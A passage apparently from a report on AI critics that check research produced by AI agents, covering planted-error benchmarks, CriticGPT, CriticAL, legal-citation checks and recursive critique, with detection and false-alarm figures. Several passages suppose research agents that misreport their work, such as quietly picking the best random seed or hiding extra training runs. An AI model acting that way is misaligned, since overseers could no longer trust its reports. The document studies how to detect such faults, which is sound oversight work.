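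Deciding what a benchmark measures still requires human judgement. The researchers validated each benchmark by hand, looking at about 25 examples and 25 model responses. When agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. The reported score for each failure is also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, so it somewhat overstates performance.

Language models also grade some of the benchmarks, and in the Petri audits Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both auditor and judge of methods that another Claude model had proposed. In one experiment, which came close to the scenario that worries Bowkis and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. This closed 65% of the measured safety gap, compared with 72% for the released version. But Sonnet 5 was optimising the Petri score, so its success depended on an AI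 judge's verdict.

The study also used a gate of three general capability tests, which missed declines in instruction following. At the sample sizes used, the gate rejected a method only if it lowered a score by roughly 11 to 13 points or more. Instruction-following scores fell with all ten reported methods, in five cases by 9.5 to 12 points, but every method passed.

Any one of these drops could be noise. But if the methods had no real effect on instruction-following, all ten results would drop by chance only about one time in a thousand, or somewhat more often because the tests reused the same 200 prompts and some of the same models. A critic that compared all ten results would therefore have good reason to flag a side effect that the gate could not establish in any single case. This comparison is possible because all ten results came from the same test, but the evidence in a safety assessment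 is usually much harder to compare.

Chen and colleagues note that some failures are too new or too rare for anyone to have built a benchmark, so their agents would have nothing to optimise. They suggest training a model to forecast which failures a new system is likely to develop. Even with a benchmark for every known failure, someone would still have to decide whether good scores on all of them mean the model is safe to release.

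## Controlled experiments: planting known errors in papers

To measure a critic's detection rate, which case reports cannot provide, researchers insert a known error into a real paper, run the critic on the altered copy and check whether its report names the error.

### How such an experiment works

Suppose a researcher changes the 74% in the honesty paper's abstract to 47% but leaves the results table alone. A critic detects this planted error only if it reports the mismatch. If it only objects to the number of test questions, it has missed the error, even if the objection is a good one. The researcher can't tell whether that objection is a false alarm, because nobody has checked the rest of the paper for faults. Experiments like this therefore measure missed errors much better than false alarms.

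Language models usually plant the errors. Zubeldia and colleagues had a model propose each edit, and a program accepted it only if the passage occurred exactly once, the citation labels stayed the same and the edited paper still compiled. They made three altered copies of each paper, each with four errors: one in a citation, one in a number, one in the mathematics and one of a general kind, such as a contradiction between the abstract and the body. In one abstract, for example, 14 dwarf galaxies became 140. Across the three copies, each type of error appeared once at each of three severity levels.

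Litvak worked with Claude to plant ten errors in each paper, drawing on a list of 62 categories of error in experimental psychology. The first set was so easy that it did not reveal differences between the systems. Litvak then made the errors harder to find, partly by deleting text.

*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* covers eight fields, from econometrics to genomics. One model wrote the errors, and another discarded those that looked like typos. It also discarded errors that nothing in the paper contradicted, unless the altered text was itself a methodological flaw. An earlier benchmark, *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025), used papers from a 2025 machine-learning conference and planted a single error in each copy, chosen to invalidate one of the paper's key claims.

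| Study | Papers | Planted errors | Best single system | All systems together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zubeldia and colleagues | 15 in astrophysics, 15 in machine learning | 357, four per copy | 70.6% and 81.1% | Not reported |
| Litvak | 10 in psychology | 100, ten per paper | 71% | 93% |
| *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* | 24 in eight fields, from a full set of 74 | Median of 46 per paper in the full set | 71.6% | 83.3% |
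| Xi and colleagues | Machine-learning conference papers | 713, one per copy | 39.1% | Not reported |

The percentages are not comparable, because the studies used different errors and scoring rules. Xi and colleagues asked each model to list the passages most likely to contain an error and counted a detection if the planted error was among the first ten. With only three passages allowed, the best model's score fell from 39.1% to 19.2%. The number of flags also matters in the other studies. Two of the review systems in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* scored 21% and 27%, but they return only five to ten comments per paper, so they could not have caught most of the planted errors.

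### Detection in astrophysics and machine learning

The study by Zubeldia and colleagues is the most detailed. All its papers appeared online in April or July 2026, after the training data of the tested models ended, so the models could not have memorised the originals. The twelve systems were:

- GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each with a short and a long prompt
- Claude Code, an agent that can run programs and download papers, with the same two prompts and Claude Opus 4.7 as its model
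- the Stanford Agentic Reviewer and two small models that their developers had trained for reviewing
- Skepthical, the team's own critic.

The short prompt was a single sentence asking for a referee report. The long prompt contained nearly 6,000 words of instructions taken from Skepthical.

| System | Astrophysics, short prompt | Astrophysics, long prompt | Machine learning, short prompt | Machine learning, long prompt |
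|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 61.3% | 63.9% | 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% | 53.3% | 43.9% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% | 37.3% | 11.1% | 51.1% |
| Claude Code | 28.8% | 61.0% | 34.4% | 73.3% |
| Skepthical (own instructions) | n/a | 70.6% | n/a | 76.7% |

With the short prompt, the three models differed by 49 points in astrophysics and 53 in machine learning. All three were among the leading models of their time, so a model's general reputation is a poor guide to how well it works as a critic. Most totals are uncertain by about six to nine points either way. Skepthical's lead over GPT-5.5 with the long prompt was statistically significant in astrophysics, but GPT-5.5's lead in machine learning was not.

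The Stanford reviewer, which reads only the first 15 pages of a paper, caught 40.7% of the errors in astrophysics, the only field in which the researchers tested it. The two small models caught less than 3% of the errors in either field. Training one of them on about 79,000 conference reviews taught it to write like a human reviewer but not to find these errors, perhaps partly because the model is small.

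More severe errors were generally easier to detect, except among general errors. In machine learning papers, the systems that worked reasonably well detected 71% of the mildest general errors, 45% of those at the middle level and 81% of the most severe. The mildest were errors such as typos and broken references, which are easy to notice. The middle level included mismatches between methods and results, and claims that refer to checks the paper never reports. These are closer to the faults that research agents make, so a critic's overall detection rate can be higher than its rate on the faults that matter most.

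### Prompts, tools and retrieval of cited papers

The long prompt helped the weaker models most. It raised Gemini's detection rate by 25 points in astrophysics and 40 in machine learning, while GPT-5.5 gained almost nothing in astrophysics and 17 points in machine learning.

Zubeldia and colleagues also tried a 471-word prompt that only listed the four kinds of error to look for, with brief examples. It produced most of the gain, so telling the model what to check accounted for much of the benefit. Xi and colleagues cite an earlier study with a similar result, in which GPT-4 struggled to find flaws when asked to review a paper as a whole but did better when asked to look for errors.

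The prompt also determined whether Claude Code used its tools. With the short prompt, it read the astrophysics papers and replied without running any code, and it caught fewer errors than a single call to the same model. With the long prompt, it wrote and ran 21 multi-line Python scripts to check numbers and equations. The next table shows the astrophysics results by type of error. Every system except Skepthical used the long prompt.

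| System | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, single call | 21% | 79% | 55% | 58% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 27% | 91% | 71% | 56% |
| GPT-5.5, single call | 18% | 80% | 76% | 73% |
| Skepthical | 47% | 80% | 74% | 82% |

The first two rows use the same model and instructions, so the difference between them comes from the tools and the extra steps the agent could take. The gains were significant for numbers and mathematics, which a script can check. In machine learning, where the papers had fewer equations, the tools made no significant difference.

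Skepthical led on citations because it always downloads the cited papers and compares them with the claims. Claude Code could also download papers, but it never did in the astrophysics runs, even with the long prompt. A laboratory that wants its critic to check sources should therefore make downloading them a mandatory step.

Compulsory retrieval did not help in machine learning, where Skepthical caught 53% of the citation errors and the best of the other systems caught 60%. Zubeldia and colleagues give two reasons. First, someone familiar with the field could reject more of the machine-learning errors without opening the cited paper, for example when a well-known method was credited to the wrong source. Of the 45 citation errors in machine learning, 14 were of this kind, compared with four in astrophysics. Second, the models' knowledge of the machine-learning literature seemed better. The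 team estimates that this accounts for about three quarters of the single models' improvement. A critic that relies on memory would probably do worse on very recent papers, which research agents may cite often.

Skepthical missed about half of the citation errors even with retrieval. It checks at most 13 statements per paper, and it missed most of these errors because it never selected the altered statement for checking. Its numerical module also missed errors mainly because it did not select the relevant statement. In mathematics, the review named 31 planted errors, but only seven appeared in the section written by the module that runs computer algebra. Models probably found most of the others just by reading the paper.

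Skepthical cost $2.41 and took about 24 minutes per paper, while a single model with the long prompt cost $0.55 and took two minutes on average. GPT-5.5 with the 471-word prompt caught 69% of the errors in astrophysics and 76% in machine learning, almost as many as Skepthical. But 17% of GPT-5.5's flags in astrophysics and 21% in machine learning were false, compared with 3% and 4% for Skepthical.

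### False flags on the clean copies

Those last four percentages are false-flag shares from the copies without planted errors. Zubeldia and colleagues call them false-positive rates. In astrophysics, the rate was below 9% for ten of the twelve systems. In machine learning, the three single models with the long prompt had rates between 11.5% and 22.7%.

The share of a critic's flags that are false can rise even when the critic raises fewer false flags. On the 15 clean machine-learning papers, GPT-5.5 raised 131 flags with the short prompt, 12 of them false, and 69 with the long prompt, nine of them false. The number of false flags fell by a quarter, but their share rose from 9% to 13% because the number of other flags fell by about half.

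These figures do not measure how often a critic rejects sound work, because the clean copies may contain real faults. Critics may have raised both false and correct flags on some papers, and rejecting those papers would have been justified.

Mathematics flags were the least reliable. Across the leading systems, the judges found 30% of them false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of general flags. Mathematics flags made up half of all false flags in both fields. An agent that receives one from these critics should redo the calculation before changing the paper.

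These results depend heavily on how the team judged the flags. A model first set aside any that were tentative or open to interpretation, so vague complaints did not count as false. Another group of flags counted as ambiguous, which also lowers the share of false flags. Skepthical's own mathematics module then judged the mathematics flags. This may have favoured Skepthical, because flags the module had raised would probably pass its check.

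The models that judged general flags often disagreed, with correlations between 0.32 and 0.58. For detections, where they only had to compare the report with a record of the planted error, the correlations were at least 0.9. Nobody checked the judgements on false flags against those of a human expert. The detection rates are therefore much more reliable than the false-flag shares.

### Missing text is harder to find than wrong text

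The best system in Litvak's test, GPT-5.5 with extended reasoning, caught 71 of the 100 errors. The worst, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93, and all seven errors they missed were omissions.

In one paper, Litvak deleted the statements about preregistration (publishing the plan of a study before collecting the data) and the statement that the authors had reported all measures, manipulations and exclusions. Without these statements, readers can't rule out that the authors tried several analyses and reported only the one that worked. No system pointed out that they were missing. Other deletions removed the explanation of how a study calculated its main measure, or a statistical transformation that a meta-analysis needs.

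Litvak knew what the paper used to contain, but the critic has only the altered version, which looks the same as a paper on a study that was never preregistered. A critic that flagged every missing assurance would catch this planted error, but it would also raise many flags on ordinary papers, and people might disagree about whether those flags were correct. One solution is to give the critic a checklist of what every paper must report, so that a missing item is a definite fault.

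Even a checklist would not reveal extra training runs if an agent claimed to have made only one. To detect them, a critic needs the logs, which none of the critics in these experiments had.

Litvak counted findings but did not measure false alarms. On the ten papers, GPT-5.5 produced 512 findings with extended reasoning. Without it, the model produced 704 but caught five fewer planted errors. The eleven systems in Litvak's results table together produced 3,641 findings, or about 364 per paper before removing duplicates. Catching 93 errors by pooling the systems' findings would therefore require a person or another critic to sort through all of them.

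### How much another critic adds

If critics missed errors independently, a few of them together would catch almost everything. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* provides a good test of this because six models reviewed the same 24 papers with the same procedure, and the combined result covers those papers too. The procedure, OpenAIReview, goes through a paper passage by passage and keeps a running summary of the definitions and claims so far.

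| Model | Share of planted errors missed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 44.2% |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 47.4% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 54.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 67.0% |
| All six, if they missed errors independently | 0.7% |
| All six, as measured | 16.7% |

The second-last figure is the product of the six miss rates:

0.284 × 0.319 × 0.442 × 0.474 × 0.546 × 0.670 ≈ 0.007.

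Together, the six models missed 24 times as many errors as they would have if their misses were independent. In that case, the other five would have caught 98% of the errors that GPT-5.5 missed, but they caught only 41%. Adding them is still useful because it raises the detection rate from 71.6% to 83.3%, but a laboratory that multiplied the models' miss rates would badly overestimate the share of errors they catch together.

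The figures would fit a pattern in which none of the six models can detect about one error in six, and their misses on the rest are independent. They would also fit a gradual range from easy to hard errors. Adding more models of the same kind would catch some of the hard errors but none of the undetectable ones. Some of the missed errors may not be errors at all. One of the researchers examined 40 of the planted errors by hand and judged 33 to be valid, two not to be errors and five to be ambiguous.

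Litvak's results show the same limit, although pooling helped more. The other systems together caught 22 of the 29 errors that the best one missed. If the systems had missed errors independently, the expected number left uncaught would have been far less than one, but seven remained. Running the same model three times found no additional errors, so the improvement came from using different systems. The most useful addition was Refine.ink, a commercial tool that costs about $50 per paper. It caught only 57 errors on its own, but more of them were ones the other systems had missed.

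Zubeldia and colleagues measured the overlap directly in astrophysics by calculating the correlation between the errors that different systems detected. A correlation of 0 means that two systems overlap no more than they would by chance, and 1 means that they catch exactly the same errors. Across six systems or groups of systems, the correlations ranged from 0.2 to 0.54. The correlation of 0.3 used in the earlier calculations for panels of critics is therefore realistic, at least for critics of finished papers.

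The correlation between Skepthical and Claude Code with the long prompt was 0.27 overall, but only about 0.04 for citation errors and for numerical errors. Skepthical read the cited papers and Claude Code wrote its own scripts, so they had different evidence. This supports Han's advice to vary the evidence and tools that critics use. But there were only 45 errors of each type, so the true correlations could be noticeably higher.

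### Errors in reasoning

*Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (Dycke and Gurevych, 2025) focused on conclusions that do not follow from the results, which are harder to define as errors than a number that contradicts a table. Dycke and Gurevych had a model extract the reasoning that leads from a paper's results through its conclusions to its main finding, make one step invalid and adjust the text to match. In one paper, the claim that a system outperformed certain earlier methods became a claim that it outperformed "all existing models".

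They then compared the automatic reviews of the original and altered papers. Reviews of the altered papers should have been more negative on average and focused more on soundness, but the faulty reasoning had no significant effect on the reviews.

The 2026 results look much better. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 caught 83% of planted false claims, 70% of broken proof steps and 47% of small changes to formulas. The lower score on formulas may be partly because the researchers ran the models without extended reasoning. Newer models probably explain some of the improvement since 2025, but the two studies also measured different things. Dycke and Gurevych looked for a change in the review as a whole. OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 makes about 19 comments on a paper, so one of them could name the planted error without making the review much more negative. A critic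 used to accept or reject papers would also have to reflect the error in its verdict.

### How planted errors differ from an agent's own

Most planted errors contradict something else in the paper, because someone changed one passage and left the rest as it was. An agent's own error may leave no contradiction, as with the faulty scoring script in the honesty project. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* widens this difference, because it discarded most errors that could not be detected from the rest of the paper. A high detection rate on planted errors shows that a critic is good at finding inconsistencies, but it is much weaker evidence that the critic can find faults that run consistently through a whole project.

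Planted misconduct can also be unrealistically open. In one example from the same benchmark, the planted sentence states that the authors tried several random seeds and reported the best run. OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 caught 85% of the errors in this example's category, which also includes misread results and confusions of cause and effect. But an agent that picks its best seed is unlikely to say so in the paper.

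Nobody knows how common each kind of error is in real papers. Litvak spread the 100 errors evenly across categories, but the kinds that critics miss could be the most common or the most important. Litvak suggests estimating the real mix from the critics' flags. If a critic catches 10% of the planted errors of one kind and finds 20 such errors in a set of real papers, the true number may be about 200. This works only if the flags are correct and planted errors are as hard to find as natural ones, and it can't estimate kinds of error that no critic catches.

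Language models wrote most of the planted errors, and they may tend to write errors that other language models easily notice. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* warns that its detection rates could therefore overstate how well the systems detect the errors that human experts care about most.

Language models also decided which errors counted as detected. The best check on this comes from Zubeldia and colleagues, one of whom judged 132 cases from one astrophysics paper without seeing the models' verdicts and reached the same verdict in 127. In the other five, the models credited a detection that the human rejected, which raised the detection rate on that paper from 31% to 35%. The team also found no sign that judges favoured critics made by their own company, though their test could not have revealed a preference that all the judges shared. Litvak only spot-checked a few verdicts and is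 uneasy about how little of the benchmark anyone has verified by hand.

Most of the papers were probably written by humans, and many had passed peer review. AI agents may make different mistakes, and their papers may contain more faults. More faults would raise the share of flags that are correct, but the detection rate could rise or fall.

The results also apply mainly to the last steps of a pipeline. The tests on citations give some idea of how a critic might do at the literature step, and the tests on numbers are relevant to the analysis step. None of these studies planted errors in an experimental plan, a training script or a set of logs. A laboratory could plant such errors in its own pipeline. For example, it could make the scoring script count every "I don't know" as honest and check whether the code critic flags the error.

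Developers have released newer models since these experiments, so the exact figures are out of date. But a newer model is not necessarily a better critic. In Litvak's test, Claude Opus 4.8 with extended reasoning caught 52 errors, while the older Opus 4.6 caught 59. The gap could be partly chance, but it is a good reason to test a new model before replacing the old one.

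## Controlled experiments: trading missed errors against false alarms

The planted-error tests mostly measure how many errors an unmodified critic misses. To choose a balance between missed errors and false alarms, a laboratory needs experiments that change the critic and measure both. Few such experiments use research papers, so most of the evidence comes from computer code, statistical models, legal citations and exam questions.

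### Spotting a flaw and naming it

An early study, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), compared two abilities that a critic needs. It trained language models to summarise one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. The same models learned to answer yes or no when asked whether a summary had a flaw, and to write a critique that pointed the flaw out.

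OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) reports that people found 50% more flaws in model-written summaries when they saw eight AI-written critiques of each summary. In summaries that someone had made misleading on purpose, people spotted the intended flaw 45% of the time with critiques, compared with 27% without them. But the models were better at recognizing that their own answers were flawed than at explaining how, and this gap did not appear to shrink in larger models.

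The gap matters because a flag has to identify a specific fault. If a model can only report that the honesty paper is probably wrong, its verdict is little more useful than a reward model's score. Nobody can tell whether the verdict is a false alarm, but if the laboratory ignores it, an error may get through. The model may not have detected a specific fault at all, since it could have based its verdict on the style of the text.

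Some newer models show a similar gap. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) tested models from 2024 and 2025 on long solutions to difficult problems, some with errors that experts had described. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at telling flawed solutions from correct ones, but worse at naming the error. The best model named the first error in 69% of the flawed science solutions. Even a model that could compare each flawed solution with a correct one matched the experts only 79% of the time, so some of the shortfall comes from doubt about where an error begins.

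Critics can also catch bugs that a yes/no model misses. McAleese and colleagues trained models to predict whether someone had planted a bug in a piece of code. Among the 10% of cases where the largest of these models was most confidently wrong, their critics still caught the bug about 54% of the time. A laboratory that requested critiques only when a yes/no model predicted an error would therefore miss some errors that its critics would have caught.

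### How CriticGPT learned from planted bugs

CriticGPT's training had four steps:

1. Contractors edited code written by ChatGPT to insert a subtle bug, then described the bug as if they had found it in a review. The researchers asked them to pick bugs that an existing critic missed at least once in three attempts.
2. The contractors compared four critiques of the altered code, three from models and one based on their own description. They rated whether each critique caught the bug, missed other severe problems, or contained nitpicks or invented problems, and how good it was overall.
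3. The researchers trained a reward model to predict the overall rankings.
4. They used reinforcement learning to train CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

Planting a bug gives raters something definite to look for. When raters compared critiques of unaltered code, they disagreed more often about which was better, and critics trained only on those comparisons did much worse. But CriticGPT learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs, so a laboratory that trains a critic on planted errors should also test it on other kinds.

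McAleese and colleagues also ran a version of CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a human had rated "flawless", most of which was not code. When it reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second raters marked down only 6% of "flawless" answers to a similar degree. Some of the other 76% of the critic's reports may have described real but minor problems. Some of the 24% may be mistaken, because people sometimes make labelling errors after reading about an invented problem, as OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) acknowledges.

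### A bonus for every flag

After training, McAleese and colleagues added a search that makes the critic look for more problems. It forces the critic to quote a passage and comment on it, samples four versions, keeps the two that the reward model scores highest, and forces each to quote another passage. After four rounds there are 28 candidate critiques. The search returns the one with the highest value of

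reward + bonus × number of highlighted passages.

Some made-up numbers show how the bonus works.

| Candidate | Reward | Highlighted passages | Total with a bonus of 0.1 | Total with a bonus of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short critique | 1.0 | 2 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Long critique | 0.1 | 5 | 0.6 | 2.6 |

The long critique has three more flags and a reward 0.9 lower, so the search selects it once the bonus exceeds 0.3 per flag. In effect, the bonus sets how far the reward can fall for each additional flag. The researchers tried four bonus values, which produced critiques with an average of two, three, four and five highlighted passages. Larger bonuses made the critiques more comprehensive but also led to more nitpicks and invented problems.

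Changing the bonus trades missed errors against false alarms, but CriticGPT's training seems to have improved the tradeoff itself. Without the search, CriticGPT was more precise and more comprehensive on naturally occurring bugs than a version of ChatGPT trained with similar computing power. The production version of ChatGPT, which had much more training, was more comprehensive but less precise. Adding the search and CriticGPT's reward model to ChatGPT made it more comprehensive still, but never highly precise. Raters ranked the critiques against each other, so these comparisons do not provide the detection rate or false-flag share needed for the threshold rule.

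Teams of humans and critics achieved a better tradeoff between missed errors and false alarms than models alone. The contractors received CriticGPT's comments and could keep, edit or delete them. They often deleted comments and seldom added their own, so they mainly screened out false alarms from a critic that caught many errors. The teams caught about as many errors as CriticGPT alone and invented fewer problems, though still more than contractors working without it.

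Critiques were less helpful on harder code. In one test, contractors had to pick which of two solutions to a competition problem worked, and CriticGPT-style critiques did not help them significantly. The researchers suspect this was because they had sampled many solutions to find convincing failures, while the critic had only one attempt at each.

### Setting the false-alarm rate in advance

Some criticisms can be turned into statistical tests. Li, Vajipey and colleagues (2024), in *CriticAL*, built a critic for statistical models, such as an equation that predicts the level of radon gas in houses. Suppose the equation ignores whether someone took the measurement in the basement or on the first floor. CriticAL then works as follows:

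1. A language model reads the equation and a description of the data, and writes a short program that calculates a summary statistic. Here that could be the difference in average radon between basements and first floors.
2. The system uses the equation to simulate many datasets and calculates the statistic for each.
3. It works out the p-value, which is the share of simulated datasets whose statistic is at least as large as the real one.
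4. If the p-value is below a chosen threshold, the system reports the discrepancy and a language model explains it in words.

At a 5% threshold, one test wrongly flags about 5% of adequate equations. But CriticAL runs 24 tests in its main experiments, and if they were independent, at least one would wrongly flag an adequate equation 71% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁴). The system therefore applies a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests and keeps the overall false-alarm rate at or below 5%.

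On simulated data, where the researchers knew whether each equation was right, the false-alarm rate closely followed the threshold they had set. CriticAL also detected more wrong equations than standard tests of the mean and variance at every false-alarm rate. Changing the threshold trades missed errors against false alarms, while choosing a better statistic allows the critic to detect more errors at the same false-alarm rate.

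In a test on artificial radon data, CriticAL wrote 20 criticisms and kept the five that were significant. Four correctly named the missing floor variable, and the fifth was true but too vague to help. An ordinary language-model critic gave generic advice. Another model that followed this advice often added every available variable, including two irrelevant ones the researchers had planted.

This approach works only if the critic can simulate the results that sound work would produce. The table applies this condition to some faults from earlier sections.

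| Possible fault | Can the critic simulate sound work? | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The rise in honesty is only noise | Yes | Simulate two equally honest copies and count how often they differ by 12 points |
| The agent reported the best of eight seeds | Yes, if the logs show all eight | Simulate the best of eight runs of a method with no effect |
| A score is too high for data with flipped labels | Yes | Calculate how often an honest method could score that high |
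| The scoring script counts every "I don't know" as honest | No | Read the script and rescore the answers |
| A cited paper does not support the claim | No | Read the cited paper |
| Factual questions are a poor measure of honesty | No | Expert judgement |

The honesty project would easily pass the first test, because with 500 questions per copy, a gap of 12 points is about four times its standard error. But the scoring script creates the gap systematically, so a test for noise cannot reveal the fault.

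Even where a test exists, its threshold sets only how often the critic flags sound work. The detection rate still depends on whether the critic proposes the right statistic, and with enough data even a trivial discrepancy becomes statistically significant. CriticAL's language model also has no access to the data, and in one case it gave poor advice about an equation that could predict negative values for a quantity that is never negative.

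### Wrong cases and wrong pages

Verma's study of altered legal citations measures the rates of missed errors and false alarms on a task that resembles a critic's work at the literature step. The citations came from court opinions and legal briefs, and the models received each passage along with the cited text.

When Verma replaced the cited case with one from an unrelated document, the fourteen model configurations caught 93% to 100% of the errors. When only the cited page was wrong, they caught 37% to 61% in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. The models tended to accept a page because it was on the right topic. In about two thirds of the missed errors that Verma examined, GPT-5 wrote that the page "expressly" or "explicitly" stated something that was not there.

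Verma then wrote a stricter prompt that told the models to check that quoted words appear on the page and that the page supports the specific claim. With this prompt, all fourteen configurations caught more wrong pages but also wrongly flagged more sound citations. Verma concludes that the prompt made the models more sceptical without making them more selective.

The figures are somewhat more favourable than that. The last column of the table estimates how many wrong pages each configuration would catch if its threshold were set for a 10% false-alarm rate, using the textbook model with two bell curves. The other figures are Verma's results for court opinions.

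| Configuration | Wrong pages caught | Sound citations flagged | Estimated detection at 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49% | 16% | 38% |
| GPT-5.4, stricter prompt | 66% | 23% | 46% |
| GPT-5.4, extended reasoning | 60% | 13% | 54% |
| GPT-5.4, both | 73% | 20% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37% | 4% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, stricter prompt | 52% | 5% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59% | 12% | 55% |
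| Gemini 2.5 Flash, stricter prompt | 78% | 36% | 43% |

By this estimate, the stricter prompt improved the curve for twelve of the fourteen configurations, made no real difference to one, and worsened it for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Extended reasoning still helped GPT-5.4 with the stricter prompt. Small differences in the last column mean little, because real scores may not follow bell curves.

The estimate also gives a different ranking from detection rates alone. Opus 4.6 caught the fewest wrong pages with the original prompt, mainly because it rarely flagged anything, but by the estimate it is one of the better critics.

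Suppose a laboratory checks 1,000 citations, 100 of which have a wrong page. With the stricter prompt, Opus 4.6 would catch 15 more errors and raise nine more false alarms. Gemini 2.5 Flash would catch 19 more errors but raise about 220 more false alarms. A prompt tuned on one model can therefore be a bad choice for another.

A simple text search could also help. Among the wrong-page errors with quotations that GPT-5 missed, 92% had quoted words that appeared nowhere on the cited page. A search would have caught most of these, though it might also flag quotations with small, legitimate changes.

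Legal analysts agreed with Verma's labels 84% to 88% of the time, so some of the altered citations may have been acceptable and some of the originals may have been wrong.

### Is a critique easier to check than the work?

People who cannot check a piece of research might still be able to check a critic's objections to it. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* with 32 graduates and multiple-choice exam questions. Some participants answered directly. Others read two people's answers, then wrote a critique that included their own answer. Others also read two of these critiques.

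On school mathematics questions, accuracy rose from 66% for direct answers to 83% for critiques, 91% for critiques of critiques, and 94% for a third level of critique. Each level takes more labour, so the researchers also compared it with votes among people at lower levels that took about as much effort. A vote among direct answers reached 82%, and a vote among critiques reached 87%. On the other four exams, critiques of critiques beat the vote among direct answers by 1.6 to 5.1 percentage points, only about one to three of the 64 questions. Their advantage over the vote among critiques was even smaller.

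The extra levels helped even less when an AI model had written the answers and critiques. On harder mathematics questions, people got 44% right alone and 69% after reading two answers from Qwen2.5-72B, which was right 63% of the time. They got 70% right when they also read the model's critiques and 66% with a further level added, so most of the gain came from seeing the answers.

Small models had trouble as critics, in different ways. When both answers it read were wrong, Qwen2.5-14B gave the right answer only 1% of the time, but when both were right, it gave a wrong answer only 2% of the time. For Gemma2-9B, the figures were 14% and 36%. Gemma rejected the answers it read more readily, so it corrected more errors but also raised more false alarms. These results may not apply to the much stronger models now available.

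FindTheFlaws has a more direct comparison. Recchia and colleagues asked models to judge whether a program was correct, and separately whether an argument about the program reached the right verdict. They scored the judgements with F1, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. The best model scored 0.98 on programs and 0.97 on arguments, but the larger share of flawed items in the argument test would be enough to explain the drop. Human experts scored 0.98 on programs and 0.89 on arguments. In this test, critiques of the programs were no easier to check than the programs themselves, and were apparently harder for people.

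The hardest cases were arguments that reached the right verdict for the wrong reason. The best model identified the flaw in 40% of them, compared with a human baseline of 26%. Experts often disagreed about these cases, so some may have no clear answer. But a critic can easily produce such an argument about a faulty paper, like the one that objects to the number of test questions and misses the scoring script. A reader who knows that the paper is faulty may accept the flag, and the agent will then repair the wrong thing. This is another reason for a flag to include a check that would show whether the objection is correct.

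### Training newer critics

Reinforcement learning can set the balance between the two mistakes as well as improve the critic. In *Second-Order Rollout*, short for *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (2026), a critic judges whether an answer is right. In one experiment it earned 0.8 for rejecting a wrong answer, 0.6 for accepting a right one and nothing for a mistake. If p is the probability that the answer is wrong, rejecting it pays more on average when

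0.8p > 0.6(1 − p),

which means when p is above 43%. With equal rewards, the threshold would be 50%.

These weights raised precision and lowered recall compared with equal rewards, and weights that favoured accepting answers did the opposite. The study evidently counts right answers as positives, so the first set of weights made the critic miss fewer wrong answers and reject more right ones, which matches the calculation.

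Other training methods aim for a better curve:

- *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a verifier for mathematical proofs with a second check on the problems it reports. This check greatly reduced the number of invented problems.
- *SPC* (2025) describes a critic that trains against a model which rewrites correct reasoning steps as wrong ones. A rewritten step counts as an error only if solutions that continue from it always fail, while at least 75% of those that continue from the original succeed. This makes the labels more reliable but leaves out errors that a later step can put right.
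- *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* (2026) describes a small critic that looks for misread table values. One version learned from errors that fixed rules had inserted, which is cheaper than having a larger model label the data.

*RefCritic* (2025) reports that its two critics averaged 68 and 77 on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find where a solution goes wrong. A higher average after training could mean fewer missed errors, fewer false alarms or both. Researchers could find out which by reporting the same critic's detection rate and false-alarm rate before and after training, ideally on real research projects.

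### Which changes improve a critic

| Change | Main effect | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Larger bonus per flag | Moves along the curve | CriticGPT, with rankings by human raters |
| Different significance threshold | Moves along the curve | CriticAL, on simulated data |
| Different reward weights | Moves along the curve | Critics of answers to questions with known solutions |
| Stricter prompt | Some of both, and worse for one model | Fourteen configurations on legal citations |
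| Extended reasoning | Improves the curve | One model on legal citations |
| Training on planted bugs | Improves the curve, at least for bugs like those planted | CriticGPT |
| Statistics chosen for each case | Improves the curve | CriticAL, on simulated data |
| A person who deletes bad flags | Improves the curve but takes time | CriticGPT with contractors |

Giving a critic more context probably improves it overall. In the talk *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz (2025) reported that OpenAI's code reviewer worked significantly better with access to the whole repository than with only the changed lines.

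A laboratory should make these improvements before choosing the threshold, because a better critic has a different trade-off curve. CriticGPT's results are relevant to the code step, but it reviewed short snippets, and McAleese and colleagues did not study bugs spread across many lines. The legal citations came with the cited page attached, whereas a critic of research often has to find the passage first. None of these experiments tested a critic on a research question or an experimental plan, so the laboratory will also need its own measurements for the early steps of a pipeline.

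## Critics on real papers and with real users

A paper without planted errors has no list of known faults to compare a critic's flags with. People can still check each flag or report whether they found it useful. These methods measure precision or something close to it, and they don't count errors that both the critic and its users missed.

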